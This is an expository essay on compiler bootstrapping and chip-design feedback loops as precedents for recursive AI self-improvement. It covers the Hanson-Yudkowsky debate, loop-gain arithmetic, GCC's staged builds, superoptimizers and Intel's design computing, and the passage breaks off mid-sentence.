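# Compiler and chip-design bootstrapping as an analogy for AI self-improvement, and where it fails

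## The analogy and the objection to it

In computing, bootstrapping means using a system to build its next version. Programmers bootstrap compilers, the programs that turn source code into something a processor can run. Chip engineers do much the same when they design new processors on computers that contain older ones. Both practices are decades old, and they are the closest precedents for an AI system that helps build a better AI system. Writers on AI draw opposite lessons from them.

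### Compilers and chip design

A compiler translates source code, the text a programmer writes, into machine code, the instructions a processor executes. Before compilers, programmers wrote those instructions by hand or in assembly language, a notation that closely matches them. An optimizing compiler produces machine code that does the same thing but runs faster or takes up less space. It may move a calculation out of a loop so that the processor does it once instead of a million times, or remove instructions whose results the program never uses.

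A compiler is itself a program, so it can compile its own source code. The first compiler for a new language can't be made this way, so programmers typically write a simple one in an older language. They then rewrite the compiler in the new language and compile it with the simple version. After that, each version compiles the next. When programmers add a new optimization, they can use the resulting compiler to compile its own source again, so that its own machine code is optimized too. This second compilation makes the compiler faster without changing its output, and ideas for further optimizations still come from people.

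Chips are also used to design their successors, though the process takes more steps. In the 1960s engineers drew circuits by hand and cut the layout patterns out of sheets of film. A current processor has billions of transistors, far too many to draw by hand, so engineers describe what the chip should do in a specialized programming language. Electronic design automation software turns this description into a pattern of transistors and wires, and simulates and checks the design. The company then sends the finished design for manufacture, a step called tape-out. Faster chips run the design software faster, which helps engineers design the next chip.

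### Good's argument and the precedents

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a still better one. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, takes this passage as a starting point.

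Later writers call the process recursive self-improvement, in which a system's improvements raise its capacity to make further improvements. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies the term to everything from people doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, and includes loops whose gains quickly fizzle out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines the process by the link between one cycle and the next. That link can run through people, AI agents, automated tests and computing hardware together, so a single program doesn't have to rewrite itself. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) includes better chip designs among the things AI might contribute.

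Sceptics dispute the word "unquestionably", because computers have improved computers for decades without an explosion. In an October 2025 interview on his podcast, Dwarkesh Patel said that compilers, better programming languages and automatic code checkers had made programmers more productive but "have not led to an explosion". His guest, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, read the same history differently: "we're in an intelligence explosion already and have been for decades". Karpathy sees compilers as early software automation and AI as more of it, with each new technology blending into the same exponential curve of economic growth. Neither reading treats AI as a special case.

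*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) states more bluntly that sixty years after Good, no architecture had shown sustained, open-ended, autonomous self-improvement. That claim describes the situation in December 2025 and covers only self-improvement with all three qualities. Ord's examples of partial automation, which he calls minor, include AI that found better optimization algorithms for training neural networks, wrote code for new AI systems and ran experiments to improve them.

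A fuller sceptical case concerns tools that improve tools. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints a 2008 exchange of blog posts in which the economist Robin Hanson imagines a firm called UberTool. The firm picks a set of tools that help to improve one another, keeps the improvements to itself, and repeats the process until it can dominate most industries. Hanson's nearest real example is Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools, and whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson notes that the team's tools do not seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. His explanation is that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate from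 a large community of builders and users. A small group working alone would miss most of those insights.

Another explanation is diminishing returns. A blog post from Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, suggests that designing machines may be like playing chess, where each addition of computation improves play by less. If a machine's intelligence grows at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its current intelligence, then after a time T it will have grown roughly as T log T, which is only slightly faster than linear growth. The machine would keep improving itself forever without an explosion.

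### Yudkowsky's five levels

Yudkowsky answered the argument from precedent in his essay "Recursive Self-Improvement" on 1 December 2008, as part of his exchange with Hanson. He argued that any solved problem has a stack of causes behind it, which he divided into five levels with admittedly rough boundaries.

| Level | What belongs to it | In human history |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive | The process that builds the mind | Natural selection, roughly constant |
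| Cognitive | The mind's own algorithms, mostly invisible to their owner | Neural circuitry, roughly constant for the last ten thousand years |
| Metaknowledge | Discoveries about how to discover | Science, mathematics, professional specialization |
| Knowledge | Facts about the world, such as how gravity works | Growing, with each discovery helping the next |
| Object level | Particular problems, such as building a bridge | Growing, and supporting more people who do research |

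Compilers and processors, like the bridge, are products. They make later work easier, as farming did when it fed people who could then specialize. Yudkowsky argues that all this feedback ran through the lower three levels while human brains stayed the same. He writes, "Inventing science is not rewriting your neural circuitry." Unchanged brains working with a growing stock of knowledge produced progress that was exponential or slightly faster.

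Yudkowsky also pointed to the evolution of the brain. Natural selection, a blind process of roughly constant strength, did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*, and the human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our body size. He inferred that better brain designs did not become steeply harder to find, at least up to the human level. If so, a process that searched for them with insight might do well.

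An AI could connect the bottom of the stack to the top. Suppose an AI stores and retrieves its memories with algorithm X and gets the ordinary programming job of writing a better one. It can install the result in itself, which changes the mind that does the next job. Yudkowsky compared this change to reinvesting the interest on a bond. An owner who spends $10 of interest every year has received $30 after three years, so the total grows in a straight line, y = mt. An owner who buys more bonds with the interest gets compound growth, dy/dt = my. Yudkowsky did not think anyone could describe a self-improving AI by solving such equations, but they show why a trend from before a feedback loop begins is a poor guide to what happens afterward. Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, was exponential while human researchers drove it. He thought it would be odd if the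 curve kept that shape once the improving computers did the research.

He predicted that progress that feeds back on itself in this way "should either flatline or blow up", because only a finely tuned law of diminishing returns would keep it at a familiar pace. One of his examples of a flatline is an optimizing compiler that rewrites itself, gets faster once and never improves again. Another is EURISKO, a program that modified its own rules for a while and then stopped making progress.

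Those examples complicate the constant-brains explanation. It fits chip design, where every round of the loop went through engineers with the same brains as their predecessors. But a compiler that processes its own code rewrites the machinery that does the work, with no engineer inside the loop, and it still soon stops improving. Yudkowsky's explanation is that such programs have far less optimizing power than a person and quickly use up their limited opportunities for improvement. So being able to rewrite that machinery is not enough, and the argument also needs the claim that a capable enough AI would keep finding changes worth making.

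The mathematics also allows a wide range of outcomes between flatline and explosion. Ord starts from the common model dA/dt = kA^r, where A is the system's capability and r expresses how strongly present capability speeds up further gains. Growth is exponential at r = 1, and above 1 capability reaches infinity at a finite date. Between 0 and 1, capability grows faster than linearly but slower than exponentially; at r = ½, for instance, it grows with the square of time. Yudkowsky could reply that most of these intermediate outcomes would still look like a flatline or an explosion on a human timescale, which would make the dispute one about speed.

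Hanson himself replied that almost anything can be described as wholly new or as another case of something familiar, and that earlier in history, too, one channel of growth had opened others. Yudkowsky answered that we can't tell whether the new feedback loop matters from a description too coarse to mention it. He is right, but his point only weakens the old trend as a forecast and doesn't provide another. His levels also depend on what counts as part of the mind. A chip engineer with a simulator can test ideas that no unaided brain could follow, and if the engineer and the simulator together count as the designer, then part of the designer has been improving all along. On that view, the disagreement is about how much of the research the improving part does.

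### Loop gain

Loop gain is how much further improvement one unit of improvement brings in the next round. Suppose a first change makes a system 10 units better and the loop gain is 0.5, so each round adds half as much as the one before. The gains are 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, and their total approaches a limit of 20. With a loop gain of 0.9, the limit would be 100. At exactly 1, every round adds another 10, so the total grows without limit, and above 1, every round adds more than the last.

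In the 2013 report, Yudkowsky borrows the same quantity from nuclear physics, where k is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. During the first human-made critical chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, Enrico Fermi's team gradually drew a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite. After each earlier pull, the neutron level rose and then leveled off because k was still below 1. The last pull raised k to 1.0006, and the level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down. Yudkowsky says he is not arguing from uranium to minds. He uses the pile only to illustrate how much can change when a multiplier crosses 1.

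He also describes a case in which self-improvement fizzles. Suppose an AI does w units of work on itself and gets back log(w) in improvement, which it reinvests. If w is 1,000 and the logarithm is natural, the first return is 6.908. Reinvesting it raises the return to 6.915, and another round adds less than 0.00001.

In real loops, the easiest improvements tend to be made first, so a gain that starts above 1 can fall below it. The choice of unit also matters. Ord points out that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent, because the rating is a logarithm of the underlying strength. Loop gain is also measured per round, so the speed of progress depends on how long a round takes, which Ord calls the generation time. It may be seconds for a better scaffold (the code, prompts and tools around a language model that turn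 it into an agent), months for a better way to train the model, and decades for a successor to the ultraviolet printing process behind the most advanced chips. A loop with a gain of 1.1 and a ten-year round would run away in theory, but it would feel like ordinary industrial progress to the people living through it.

### Two ways to stall

People who say that the old loops stalled can mean two things. One is that the system reached a ceiling, either because the loop gain stayed below 1 or because there was too little left to improve. Ord mentions limits such as the best possible silicon chip, the best neural network for a given amount of computing power, gaps in the training data, and weaknesses in the AI that starts the process. A compiler run repeatedly on the same source code reaches its ceiling almost at once.

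The other is that progress continued, but only because outside inputs kept growing. Chips improved exponentially for decades under Moore's Law, but Ord notes that this took increasing amounts of labour and capital, as new ideas became harder to find and researchers duplicated one another's work. The economist Charles Jones built this pattern into a 1995 growth model that several recent models of AI progress use as their starting point. In Jones's model, a fixed number of researchers cannot sustain even exponential growth in technology, which requires the number of researchers to keep growing.

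The sceptic's case would be stronger if chip design had hit a ceiling, because better designers would not have helped much. If progress instead depended on a growing workforce, an AI able to do the researchers' work might supply what the added workers had supplied. Whether that would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration, in which the growth rate rises while labour, computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed, depends on how fast new ideas get harder to find.

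### What to ask of each case

Neither compilers nor chip design led to runaway self-improvement, but both differ from AI research in several ways, so there are several possible explanations. The tools may have left the designers' own brains unchanged, they may have been weak optimizers, the available improvements may have run out, or each round of improvement may have been too slow. To tell these explanations apart, we need to ask what a given loop improves, who proposes the changes, who judges them, and what limits the pace.

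The first two questions are easy to confuse. In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) use "improver" for whatever proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes, and they warn that a system can get steadily better at its tasks while its improver stays the same. When a compiler compiles itself, the program gets faster, but most of the improver consists of programmers. The constant-brains claim is about those programmers.

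An evaluator, which may be a test suite, a benchmark, a simulator, a proof checker or a person, judges whether a change is an improvement. Compilers are easy to evaluate because tests can compare the behaviour and speed of the old and new programs. If the evaluator stays fixed while the system improves, it may eventually be unable to distinguish good changes from bad. Ord raises a related worry that much recent AI progress has come from training on tasks with automatically checkable answers, and that performance may level off on other tasks.

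In every loop, a round takes at least as long as its slowest step, whether that is a factory run, a training run or a careful review, no matter how much the other steps speed up. Ord thinks AI probably has such a minimum too. If each round still improved the system by a fixed proportion, growth would eventually become exponential, perhaps at a far faster rate than human researchers ever managed.

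## An optimizing compiler run on its own code

The standard way to build GCC, the GNU project's free compiler, includes running the compiler on its own code. *Makefile Targets*, a page of GCC's developer manual, describes a default procedure that compiles the same source three times and lets developers compare the last two results. If the compiler works properly, those results are identical.

### Three builds from one source

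Suppose programmers add a new optimization to GCC's source. An older compiler translates that source into a program called stage 1. Stage 1 applies the new optimization to whatever it compiles, but its own machine code came from the older compiler and lacks the optimization. Stage 1 then compiles the same source to produce stage 2, whose machine code includes the optimization. Stage 2 compiles the source again to produce stage 3.

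To see why stage 3 should match stage 2, write S for the source and C₀ for the old compiler. Then

C₁ = C₀(S), C₂ = C₁(S), C₃ = C₂(S).

C₁ and C₂ are two translations of the same program, so if both are correct, they give the same output for any given input. Both compile S, so C₁(S) = C₂(S), which means C₂ = C₃. Every later round would produce the same file, so that file is a fixed point of the loop.

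A mismatch normally means that stage 2 has compiled the source incorrectly, and GCC's developers ask users to investigate and report it as a potentially serious bug. On a few systems the files always differ for unrelated reasons, so users have to turn the comparison off. If GCC kept changing with every rebuild, it would therefore fail the test, even if each build ran faster than the last.

Any gain in speed comes between stage 1 and stage 2, and a further gain requires someone to change S. Ben Lynn's tutorial *Compiler Quest* compares this kind of bootstrapping to a role-playing game. The player starts with a dreadful compiler that can barely build itself, adds a feature, recompiles to "gain a level", and finds the next feature easier to write. Lynn's third compiler produces much shorter code than the second because it omits steps an expression doesn't need. Recompiling the second compiler's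 source would never have produced this optimization, which Lynn admits to understanding only after experimenting.

### Yudkowsky's argument and his exception

In the 2008 exchange, Yudkowsky explained why a self-compiling compiler speeds up only once. An optimizing compiler must preserve the relation between a program's inputs and outputs, which still leaves plenty of room to improve most programs. But a compiler's output is itself optimized code, so after compiling itself, it still makes the same optimizations and misses the same ones. It produces the same code faster, but is no better at improving programs, including itself. In a follow-up essay, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he compared such a compiler to a bond owner who spends the interest.

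He also noticed an exception. Suppose a compiler searches through so many possible optimizations that it normally runs out of time and applies whatever it has found. A faster copy of that compiler gets further before the deadline, so the second output can be better than the first, and the simple fixed-point argument no longer applies.

Yudkowsky supposed that the first pass makes the compiler 20% faster, so that it gets 20% more searching done in the same time. If the speedup is proportional to the amount of searching, the second pass yields 1.2 × 20% = 24% over the original, and the third yields 1.24 × 20% = 24.8%. With xₙ for the total gain after n passes, the rule is xₙ₊₁ = 0.2(1 + xₙ), and the total approaches

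0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 + … = 0.2 / (1 − 0.2) = 0.25.

Each pass adds a fifth as much as the one before, so the loop gain is 0.2 and the compiler never becomes more than 25% faster than at the start. For a first gain of g, the total gain approaches g / (1 − g), which is finite as long as g is below 1. On these assumptions, the first pass would have to double the compiler's speed for the gains to grow without limit.

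Yudkowsky himself called it unrealistic to assume linear returns, where twice as much searching always yields twice the speedup, even after the easy improvements are gone.

### Why recompiling stops helping

One reason is that the specification is fixed. A compiled program must still do what its source says, and for any given job there is a best possible program. *Superoptimizer* (Massalin, 1987) describes a program that tries every sequence of instructions, shortest first, until it finds one that does the job. One test was a function that returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. An ordinary compiler used nine instructions, and clever programmers could do it in six. Massalin's search found a version with four, the minimum on that processor, so no designer could do better there, however intelligent. On a different chip, the Intel 8086, three instructions are enough.

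The set of optimizations is also fixed, because a conventional compiler applies rules that people have written, and recompiling it doesn't add any. *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers add a rule to LLVM, the optimizer behind the Clang compiler and many others. Someone reports a case that LLVM handles badly. Developers then generalize the case into a rule, use a proof tool to check that the rule preserves a program's meaning, and estimate whether it makes the code faster.

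The inventive step is generalizing from a reported case to a rule that covers similar ones. One report concerned programs that shift the number 4 to the right by x binary places and keep only the last digit. In binary, 4 is 100, so that digit is 1 only when x is 2, and the compiler can replace both operations with the test x = 2. The developers' rule covered every power of two, and also numbers such as 15 (binary 1111), for which the test becomes x < 4. An AI coding agent working from the same report missed the second group. None of the agents that Xu and colleagues tested matched the human developers on both correctness and usefulness, though newer models have since replaced the ones those agents used.

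Finally, the speed of the compiler rarely limits how fast people find new optimizations. In 1998 the computer scientist Todd Proebsting proposed, half in jest, that advances in compilers double the speed of programs every 18 years. Scott (2001), in *On Proebsting's Law*, checked this by comparing the speed of standard test programs with and without optimization. Optimization made programs that mostly handle whole numbers 3.3 times as fast, and scientific programs 8.1 times as fast. Over the 45 years since compiler research began, those gains average about 2.8% and 4.9% a year. Hardware was improving by about 60% a year, so compiler research should have sped up enormously if slow computers had been the main obstacle to better optimizations. The main obstacle was instead that good ideas were hard to find or that there was little left to gain.

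Compilers have also become slower as they have improved. The blog post *On Proebsting's Law* (2022), which shares Scott's title, compares versions of LLVM from 2010 and 2020. The newer one took about 2.2 times as long to compile a graphics library with full optimization, and most of the resulting code ran 10 to 20% faster. The figures are rough, since they come from an evening's experiment on one carefully tuned library, but they suggest that optimization came to take much more computing time for a modest gain in speed.

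The constant-brains explanation accounts for only part of this. It accounts for the missing ideas, which had to come from people, and for why a faster compiler did little to speed up the people looking for them. It doesn't explain the four-instruction minimum, which would limit any designer. A designer who can edit the source can do one thing that recompiling can't, which is to change the machine code the compiler produces, as long as the programs it compiles keep their meaning.

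### Compilers that search

Superoptimizers, as programs like Massalin's came to be known, test Yudkowsky's exception, because they find new rewrites themselves and a faster one can search further. But the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. Warren (2008), in *A Hacker's Assistant*, describes a superoptimizer that took 0.33 seconds to try three-instruction programs for one problem and 101 seconds, about 306 times as long, to try four-instruction programs for another. Warren estimated that five instructions would take about ten hours. A search that runs 20% faster gets a little further through the programs of one length but seldom reaches the next length. At Warren's ratio, searching one instruction further in the same time would take 32 successive speedups of 20%. The second pass in Yudkowsky's example would add four percentage points if returns were linear,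 but with a superoptimizer it would usually add nothing.

Much larger speedups do help. Massalin's first version compared candidates with the original program by working out their complete logic. It tested about 40 programs a second and could handle sequences of three instructions. Massalin then changed the superoptimizer to run each candidate on a few well-chosen inputs, which most wrong programs fail at once. That raised the rate to 50,000 a second. Massalin also excluded sequences that a shorter sequence could replace, and the search then reached 12 instructions in several hours. The 1,250-fold speedup came from a person's idea about how to search, and it was far larger than recompiling the same search could have given.

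*Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2012) used a random search instead of trying every program. Its system, STOKE, makes random changes to a program and usually keeps those that lower a score combining errors and estimated running time. It sometimes accepts a worse version to avoid getting stuck. Proving every candidate equivalent to the original would be too slow, so STOKE first counts the wrong output bits on test inputs and attempts a proof only for promising candidates. For a multiplication routine from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, it found code 1.6 times as fast as GCC's and slightly faster than an expert's handwritten version. STOKE's code used one instruction for the whole multiplication, while GCC's did four smaller multiplications and combined the results.

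A fixed specification therefore doesn't prevent discoveries. STOKE found a different method of doing the same calculation, one that nobody had supplied as a rule. However, STOKE worked only on code without loops, so it could improve fragments of its own program but not the search as a whole.

The closest experiment to Yudkowsky's exception is probably Souper, a superoptimizer that stops searching for a rewrite when its time runs out. In *Souper*, Sasnauskas, Ketema and colleagues (2017) ran it on the source of LLVM and Clang, nearly three million lines. It found about 7,900 distinct optimizations and applied them 85,000 times. The resulting Clang was 4.4% smaller but about 2% slower, for reasons the team could not explain, though earlier versions of Souper had produced speedups. The first compilation with Souper often took 5 to 25 times as long as usual. Stored results made later compilations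 much faster by avoiding repeated searches, but they did not make Souper better at new ones. Because the first pass made the compiler slower, there was no speed gain to use in searching for further optimizations.

Souper was more useful as a source of suggestions for people. As *Future Directions for Optimizing Compilers* (2018) explains, each optimization Souper finds applies to one pattern of instructions, with particular constants and number sizes. Someone has to turn it into a general rule. Sasnauskas and colleagues did this by hand for 40 optimizations in Microsoft's Visual C++ compiler, and the new rules made a build of Windows 10 about 0.02% smaller. LLVM's developers also adopted some of the optimizations Souper found. Each adopted rule left Souper with less to find, which reduced the potential gain from the next round.

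These systems searched for individual rewrites without people, but runaway self-improvement still did not follow. That fits Yudkowsky's view that such programs are much weaker optimizers than people. Massalin's quick test is an example of the kind of idea they do not produce.

### Compilers that learn from their own runs

Profile-guided optimization gives a compiler information that isn't in the source code. Developers run a program on typical work, record which parts it uses most, and rebuild it to make those parts faster. GCC can do this to itself. The stage 1 compiler builds a version of GCC that counts how often each part of its code runs. That version then compiles GCC, and the final build uses the counts. In tests on GCC 3.3, an old version, this made the compiler about 7% faster at compiling C programs.

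*BOLT* (2018) describes a tool that rearranges a finished program's machine code so that frequently used pieces sit close together in memory, where the processor can fetch them quickly. Its developers at Facebook tried it on a version of Clang that had already been through profile-guided optimization and optimization across source files, and it still made Clang 15% faster at building itself. One reason was that compilers often copy a function into several places, and part of the function may run often in one copy but rarely in another, a difference the earlier profile had not captured.

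That 15% is close to Yudkowsky's imaginary 20%, and with linear returns it would grow to 17.6%. But a faster Clang doesn't add new kinds of optimization to BOLT. If Clang does the same work after the rearrangement, it uses the same parts about as often, so a second profile contains little new information and most of the benefit comes in the first round.

A language model can add new rules. *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026) showed this with a system that rewrites parts of LLVM and uses Clang's own speed as the score. The system rewrote the rules for when to copy a function into the place that calls it, while a separate check ensured that every choice preserved the program's meaning. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, starting from a rule that never copied anything, got stuck 2.4% below LLVM's hand-tuned version. The newer Gemini 3 Pro started from the same rule and also failed to beat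 the hand-tuned version after about a week. When it started from the older model's best attempt instead, it beat the hand-tuned version by 0.61%. In this case speed did limit the search for new ideas, because the system had to rebuild the compiler and time it on real work. But a 0.61% faster Clang shortens that work very little. Even if the gain grew in proportion to the speed of the search, the total would only reach 0.614%.

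## Chip engineers who use computers

A compiler that recompiles itself soon stops improving because its source code stays the same, but chip design can keep improving because engineers produce a new design for every generation of processors. *High Performance Computing for Silicon Design* (Krishnapura, Nallapa and colleagues, 2009) describes about 65,000 servers that Intel used for this work. For several quarters before a design was finished, engineers ran more than 100,000 simulation jobs on it every week.

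They also needed computers to prepare the design for the factory. At the time, factories printed features as small as 22 nanometres with light of a 193-nanometre wavelength, which blurs such fine patterns. Engineers therefore distorted the pattern on each printing mask so that the blurred image came out right. According to EnterpriseTech's *Inside Intel's 610K Core EDA System* (2013), calculating the distortions took days, and the most complex layers needed up to 30,000 processor cores. Intel was using chips that Moore's Law had already made possible to produce the smaller features needed to continue it.

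### Computers from 1998 and 2018

In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky proposed measuring the strength of this loop by imagining a sudden change in a process's output and asking how its rate of progress would change. He used bonds as an analogy. An unexpected $10,000 would raise the later yearly earnings of an investor who reinvests half of any money he receives, but not those of someone who buys $100 of bonds a year regardless.

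Yudkowsky imagined two changes to the computers that Intel's engineers use. In the first, they can use only the kind available in 1998, ten years before he was writing. In the second, they get computers from 2018, sealed so that they can't learn how the machines work. If the feedback loop between better computers and faster chip design were strong, progress would slow drastically in the first case and speed up about tenfold in the second. Yudkowsky expected "not all that much" to happen. He guessed that the usual 18-month doubling would take 19 months with the old computers and 17 with the new ones.

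That guess implies a very weak response to computing power. With an 18-month doubling, computers become about 100 times as fast in ten years, while shortening the doubling time from 18 months to 17 makes progress only 6% faster. Economists would express this as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. Here it is

ln(18/17) / ln(100) ≈ 0.012,

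so 1% more computing power would speed up chip progress by about a hundredth of a percent. Yudkowsky had never worked at Intel, and he invited anyone who had to correct him.

### An input can be necessary without being the limit

The commenter GenericThinker replied that the claim was simple to disprove. Modern processors are too complex to design without a computer, and engineers have to simulate them before manufacture to catch logical errors. The commenter thought that 1998 hardware could not simulate the research chips Intel was then building. Yudkowsky answered that Intel would use clusters of the slower machines, and that the extra cost would be a tiny part of its income. In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky noted that the largest Core i7 processor had over two billion transistors and that engineering on this scale required computers.

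Both could be right, since engineers may be unable to work without an input and still gain little from having more of it. In the 1998 case engineers lose something they need, while in the 2018 case they get more of something they already have, so there is no reason to expect the two effects to be the same size.

Intel's spending suggests that the old computers would have been a bigger handicap than Yudkowsky guessed. EnterpriseTech reports that, by Intel's measure of speed on design software, one of its newest server chips did 25 times as much work as a chip from about 2004. At that rate of improvement, a chip ten years out of date would do roughly a fiftieth of the work of a new one. Intel was spending several tens of millions of dollars a year on design servers, so buying fifty times as many would have cost well over a billion dollars. It also spent about four dollars on design software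 for every dollar on servers, and the software vendors charged by the server. Intel might have managed with fewer simulations, but the cost of running the same number would not have been trivial.

The effect of the 2018 computers is harder to estimate. Between 2009 and 2013 Intel more than tripled its design computing while keeping its server budget flat, because newer servers did more work for the money. It could have bought more, since it spent about 17% of its revenue on research and development, and another $50 million of servers would have been a bargain if they had brought its chips to market much sooner. Intel (2025) reports that all its spending on information technology was between 1.6 and 2.1% of revenue in 2022 to 2024. Intel probably wouldn't spend so little if it thought a shortage of computers was holding it back.

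However, adding computers does not have the same effect as using faster ones. Shesha Krishnapura, the engineer in charge of Intel's design servers, told EnterpriseTech that processor speed limited 90% of the design workload and that most of the programs could use only one core at a time. Even when vendors rewrote a logic simulator to use eight threads, it ran at most 2.3 times as fast. Engineers often submitted a design in the evening and looked at the failures the next morning. A second server would not have cut that wait to a few hours, but a sealed machine from 2018 might have.

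A commenter named Jed, who had spent two years in Intel's process engineering group, made a similar point. Engineers simulate a chip's physics to find its slowest paths, and the better the simulation, the less safety margin they have to leave. Jed estimated that the time needed to design a chip would fall almost in proportion to the increase in computing power, an elasticity near 1. But the manufacturing process sets the number of transistors that fit on a chip, and improving that process takes physical experiments that faster computers can't speed up. Jed therefore assumed, in what he called a very conservative assumption, that computing power had no effect on process development. Intel would then use its faster computers to try more radical designs with the same number of transistors.

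Jed's and Yudkowsky's estimates are largely about different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Moore's Law originally described the number of transistors on a chip. If that depends mainly on the factory, Yudkowsky's low estimate could be about right even though the designers would benefit enormously. But the speed of the finished chips also depends on their design, so if that is the question, Yudkowsky's estimate is probably too low.

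The slowdown in single-core speed that began in about 2004 also provided a partial test. Much design software depended on the speed of a single core, so Yudkowsky asked Jed whether Moore's Law would now slow down. The newer chip in Intel's comparison was 25 times as fast as the 2004 processor, but it had eight cores, so each core was only about three times as fast. Doubling every 18 months for eight years would have made each core 40 times as fast. Yet Yudkowsky reported in 2013 that the number of transistors per square centimetre had stayed on its old trend. The speed of a single core therefore can't have been the main limit on chip density.

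Intel could also run many more simulations side by side, and it says the computing its designers needed grew by about 34% a year over a decade. Much of that growth went into keeping up with more complicated chips. Intel's *High-Performance Computing for Silicon Design* (2010) describes the computing demand from tape-out alone as growing exponentially with each generation of manufacturing. Jed, too, had seen design cycles stay about the same length while chips became hundreds of times more complex. Better computers let engineers keep designing new chips, but did not shorten the time between generations.

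Design time can still fall. Intel's 2025 report lists a 19-week reduction in the pre-manufacturing part of the design cycle, although better software could explain this as easily as faster processors. Intel also says that its engineers run more than 273 million jobs a week and that replacing old servers speeds up chip design. Intel sells server chips, so it has an interest in saying this, but the effect is unlikely to be zero.

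### Engineers who run on their own chips

Yudkowsky compared Intel with an imaginary company whose engineers are software running on the chips they design. The engineers are uploads, exact simulations of human brains, and every improvement in the chips makes them think faster. It does not make them more intelligent, so Yudkowsky thought the comparison left out the most interesting part of the problem.

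Let s be the speed of computers and t calendar time. If we choose the unit of time so that speed grows by a factor of e in each unit, Moore's Law is s = e^t. Yudkowsky's central assumption is that speed depends instead on y, the amount of time researchers have experienced, so that s = e^y. Human brains run at a constant speed, so until now y and t have grown together, and the historical record fits both formulas equally well.

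The two formulas come apart once the researchers run on the chips. If computers are twice as fast, the researchers experience two years for every calendar year. Their experienced time therefore grows at the rate s:

dy/dt = e^y.

To solve this, put everything that contains y on one side, which gives e^(−y) dy = dt. Integrating both sides gives −e^(−y) = t − C, where C is a constant, and so

y = −ln(C − t).

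The speed of the computers is then s = 1/(C − t), which goes to infinity as t approaches C. If y is 0 when t is 0, C equals 1, which is about 26 months for a doubling time of 18 months.

Yudkowsky gave a simpler version in 2013. The first doubling takes 18 months, the next takes 9 because the researchers are now twice as fast, the one after that takes 4.5, and the total approaches 36 months. This is longer than 26 months because the researchers speed up only at the end of each doubling.

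This loop passes the test that Intel fails. If the uploads received chips from six doublings ahead, they would immediately work 2⁶ = 64 times as fast, and their progress per calendar year would increase by the same factor. Yudkowsky guesses that chips equally far ahead would have saved Intel's human engineers one month in eighteen.

Infinite speed is physically impossible, and Yudkowsky called the whole scenario unrealistic. He assumed that the factories, their investors and the customers all run at the speed of the chips, and that robots and sensors improve just as quickly, so researchers never wait for experiments. He also assumed that chips are still far from their physical limits. A temporary obstacle would matter less, because uploads running 64 times as fast as human researchers would need only about eight weeks to get past one that would take the humans ten years.

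Hanson objected that the model leaves out things that even the simplest models of economic growth include, and that a loop in which each factor helps the next one grow doesn't necessarily produce accelerating growth. Yudkowsky agreed with the second point, since the same substitution can give slow growth if the original returns are poor enough. But he claimed that Moore's Law had shown exponential returns with researchers of constant speed, so faster researchers should get better returns.

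Yudkowsky had made a similar argument to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose graph of Moore's Law continued at the same pace even after a $1,000 computer had a billion times the power of a human brain. As Yudkowsky recalls the conversation, Kurzweil suggested that chips might get harder to improve at the same rate as the machines improving them got smarter. Yudkowsky saw no reason for the two rates to match. A mind running a million times as fast as ours would experience a year every 31 seconds, and he doubted that such minds would still take 18 months to produce the next generation of hardware.

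That argument is convincing for the thinking involved in chip research, but much of the work is not thinking. Yudkowsky gives the example of particle physics, where physicists who thought twice as fast would mostly still be waiting for an accelerator. He replies that most laboratories close at night, which suggests that their equipment is not usually what limits them. But factories probably do limit chip research, much as accelerators limit particle physics. By 2013 Yudkowsky no longer expected Moore's Law to play much part in an intelligence explosion, partly because factories take so long to build that an AI would first look for better software or more of the existing hardware.

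### Engineers and their tools as one system

Yudkowsky had presented his test as an answer to the commenter Tim Tyler, who, in Yudkowsky's paraphrase, kept saying that Moore's Law was already recursive because chip engineers use computers. Tyler denied saying exactly that but defended the general idea. He thought Yudkowsky was overlooking indirect benefits, since Intel's chips may do little for Intel directly but help the people who write its design software, build its monitors and put useful information on the internet. He also thought that looking only at brains misses most of human intelligence. The same brains that once built mud huts now build spaceships, a difference he attributed to culture and machines.

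This objection makes Yudkowsky's test less informative than it looks. Sealed computers delivered only to Intel would not help those outside suppliers. If everyone in the economy got them, the effect on Intel might be considerably larger. But Tyler did not estimate how much larger, and without an estimate his view cannot explain the pace of Moore's Law.

Chip design is good evidence that tools can change what people are able to think about. In a hardware description language such as Verilog or VHDL, designers can write that two numbers should be added, and a logic synthesis program chooses the gates, small groups of transistors that each perform one logical operation. The simplest circuit for adding two 64-bit numbers is small but slow, because each digit depends on the carry from the digit before it. Faster circuits work out the carries in advance but use more gates. The designer states how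 fast the addition must be, and the program looks for a circuit that meets the target.

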